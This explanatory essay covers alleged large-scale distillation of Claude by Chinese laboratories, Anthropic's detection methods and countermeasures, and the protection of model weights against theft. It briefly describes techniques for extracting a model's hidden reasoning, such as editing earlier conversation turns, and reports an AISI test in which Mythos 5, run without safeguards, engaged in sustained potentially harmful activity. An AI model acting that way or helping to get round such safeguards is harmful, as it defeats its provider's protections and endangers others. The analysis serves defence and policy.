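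Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for connections between accounts. DeepSeek's accounts sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Anthropic used request metadata to trace DeepSeek's campaign to particular researchers, and matched the metadata from Moonshot's campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's public product plans. Anthropic detected that campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of Claude's release.

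One reseller's network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, which makes a mistaken ban more likely. Honest users can also look coordinated. For example, 300 students doing the same data analysis assignment from one campus network will send very similar requests on the same evening. Anthropic can't just exempt educational accounts, because they were among the routes that fraudulent users exploited most often.

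Later campaigns show how widely a distiller can spread its requests. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) gives the totals for Alibaba in spring 2026, from a letter Anthropic wrote on 10 June. The other totals in the table come from Anthropic's September report. The averages are calculated as if every account were active throughout, so they understate the daily use of accounts that Anthropic banned early.

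| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million in a day | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |

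A limit of 100 exchanges a day would have slowed Zhipu and interfered with Alibaba at its peak, but it would hardly have affected Moonshot or Xiaomi. It would also have annoyed programmers whose software sends Claude hundreds of requests in an afternoon.

Quotas still make distillation harder. Under the same limit, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts to make 3 million exchanges in a day. Each extra account needs an email address, a way to pay and a plausible location, and investigators can use anything two accounts share to link them. Quotas and searches for coordinated accounts therefore work better together than alone.

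### Seven laboratories by September

By September, Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, including all three from February. Alibaba's was the largest it had ever measured, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July, and evidently continued after Anthropic had identified it. Those months overlap with the period covered by the June letter, so the two totals can't be added together. But at least 122 million exchanges either took place after 5 June or were missing from the letter's count.

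When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Some accounts in the new pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because laboratories often use the same resellers. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against the whole campaign at once.

Anthropic has few ways to punish an organisation that distils its models without permission. The restrictions that the laboratories allegedly broke are contractual, so any remedy would depend on enforcing Anthropic's terms of service and not on copyright, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Osmonbekov (2026) writes in Fortune that American export controls didn't cover unauthorised distillation at scale. Microsoft was able to persuade a court to seize a website run by the people who had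 stolen its customers' keys, but a court order against Alibaba would be much harder to enforce if Alibaba ignored it and its home government took its side.

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as their own, and saved exchanges to train their models, so they didn't have to write all the prompts themselves. The almost 300,000 Moonshot requests in the table came from customers in this way. They were especially hard to distinguish from ordinary use because real people with ordinary problems had written them.

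The customers did not know that an American company could read what they wrote. One, whom Anthropic considers likely to have links to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a single person, taken from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Anthropic learned of this surveillance only because Moonshot had misled the customer. Most of the customers were presumably doing nothing wrong, and some had included names, company data or working passwords in what they wrote.

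The relaying also complicates comparisons between models. Anyone who judged Kimi by using Moonshot's service during those ten days may sometimes have been judging Claude. A tester who downloads the weights and runs them privately avoids this problem.

### Zhipu's attempt on Fable

Anthropic found no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public can't use. Only one case in its September report involved a model of that class, Fable. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, appears to have tried to copy Fable's hacking skills. Fable's safeguards made the answers less useful, and Zhipu eventually gave up. Its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

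Safeguards that Anthropic had built against hackers therefore also protected Fable from a competitor, but they only diverted Zhipu to other models. A provider with strict safeguards gains little if a rival with a comparable model has looser ones, so providers have good reason to share what they learn about distillation.

Zhipu was preparing GLM-5.3 at the time. If Anthropic's account is right, that model's ability to find security flaws may come partly from the American models Zhipu used, though nobody has shown how much. The companies that made those models can't restrict what people do with GLM-5.3 now that its weights are public.

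To make Claude's reasoning harder to collect, Anthropic now has Claude summarise it, which makes saved transcripts less useful for training. Fable 5.1 also stops new API accounts from changing the earlier part of a conversation, a common way to get Claude to reveal its full reasoning. These measures don't stop everyone. One laboratory tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign. The summaries also show less to honest users, such as a programmer who wants to know why Claude made a mistake.

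Anthropic can also require identity checks for accounts that show signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans those that fail. These checks should help against fake customers. They do less against laboratories like SenseTime, which Anthropic says bought transcripts from intermediaries whose users had access to Claude. SenseTime could train on those transcripts without sending requests to Claude.

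### How much the laboratories gained

Few of the accused companies have answered in detail. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request made outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit.

China's government has been more forthcoming. On 9 September, the day before Anthropic's report, the Commerce Ministry rejected similar accusations from several US agencies as groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. In June, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, made a similar argument about the accusations against Alibaba, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against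 Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Anthropic accused SenseTime as well three months later.

Distillation is common, but this doesn't answer the complaint about false identities and stolen payment cards. A better objection is that outsiders can't check most of the evidence, which is in Anthropic's logs. Anthropic says that other companies, which it didn't name, confirmed some of the February attributions.

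Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion because it supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. It argues that Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends in significant part on copying American models, which would mean that this progress doesn't show the restrictions have failed. Austin Horng-En Wang, of the American research organisation RAND, suggested that Anthropic may have chosen to publish in February to strengthen the case against selling China more chips. That motive might explain the timing, but it isn't evidence that the logs are inaccurate.

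Erik Cambria, a professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, said the line between legitimate and adversarial use is often blurry. Suppose a Chinese company pays for Claude through a reseller and its engineers use it to write software for training their own model. They are breaking Anthropic's regional rule, and their model may improve, but they haven't trained it on Claude's answers. Anthropic reports that Alibaba did some of this in addition to distillation.

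The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a model improved. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 1,000 words, the total would be 151 billion words, a small fraction of the trillions that developers use in the first stage of training a large model but a huge amount for the later stages, which teach it to reason and use tools. The benefit also depends on how good the answers were and how many the laboratory discarded. Anthropic says its own research produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, which makes a real benefit plausible but doesn't show how much Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, gained.

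Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build Kimi K3, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that outside researchers pointed to a lack of evidence and that some credited the model's technical innovations.

Anthropic's September report doesn't support the White House's version either. The relayed Moonshot requests went mostly to Opus, and the report describes no attempt by Moonshot to distill Fable. Also, the public could use Fable 5 only for three days in June and then again from 1 July, and Kimi K3 came out in July. Moonshot could have collected some answers, but it would have had to train on them and test the result within weeks. Kimi K3 more plausibly benefited from Opus.

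The best test would be to train the same model twice, with and without Claude's answers, and let outsiders compare the results. An accused company has little reason to do this, but an independent group could try a smaller version with an open-weight student model and a teacher model whose provider gave permission. That would at least show how quickly the gains level off as the number of exchanges grows.

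### Guarding the file

Distilling a model takes weeks of requests, and the provider can study every one of them. But a thief needs to copy the weights only once, so the provider's computer security has to stop the first attempt.

The security that model weights need depends on who might try to steal them. In 2024, RAND published a scheme with five security levels, each meant to withstand a more capable kind of attacker than the last.

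| Security level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

RAND's security levels make a company's claims easier to judge. A provider that claims level 3 is saying that it expects to stop a criminal gang but perhaps not a foreign intelligence agency, which is more informative than calling its security "industry-leading." RAND doubted that companies could reach level 5 soon or without government help.

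A company can protect a model's weights by keeping fewer copies, allowing fewer employees to access them and requiring two people to approve any access. It can also limit how fast data leaves its servers. If the weights take up a terabyte (a million megabytes) and the servers can send out only one megabyte a second, copying them would take more than 11 days, which gives the company time to notice. The limit would hardly affect customers who receive text, because a megabyte holds well over 100,000 words.

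A model is harder to protect when many people use it, because it has to run on many machines, often in other companies' data centres. Employees also need access to update it and repair faults. The highest security levels would make this work slower and more expensive, so a provider has a commercial reason to choose a lower one.

When Anthropic introduced stricter security for its models in 2025, it said the measures should stop most attackers, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and states that specifically target the company. It therefore did not claim protection at the two highest of RAND's security levels. This matters because a state may have both the most to gain from stealing the weights of a model that is good at hacking and the computers to run it.

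Outsiders can't easily check such claims. One of Anthropic's risk reports covers the security of its weights in an appendix of about two pages. Some secrecy is sensible, since a full description of the defences would help an attacker. An auditor could examine the defences privately and publish only the security level they reach. In December, six companies agreed to hire auditors, who could do this if their contracts cover the security of weights as well as the safety of models.

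Models that are better at hacking also make the weights harder to protect. Anthropic revised its appendix on the subject in its August 2026 risk report, and the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) attributes changes throughout the report mainly to concerns about hacking. It traces these concerns to an AISI test in which Mythos 5, running with internet access and without its normal safeguards, engaged in sustained, potentially harmful activity. A provider can use such a model to find flaws in its own systems before an attacker does, but it then has to monitor what the model does inside its network.

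No theft of a leading hosted model's weights seems to have been publicly confirmed. LLaMA's weights leaked after Meta had given them to researchers. The outsiders who gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor could use the model but didn't obtain its weights.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has succeeded. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the provider's service would continue as usual. An intelligence agency that had the weights would keep quiet, and a company that discovered the theft might not want its customers or investors to know.

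A provider that discovered a theft could still warn governments and, if the model was good at hacking, use its own copy to find flaws in important software before the thief did. A law requiring providers to report a theft to a government body within days would help, because the people who maintain that software won't know to hurry their repairs unless someone tells them the model has been stolen.
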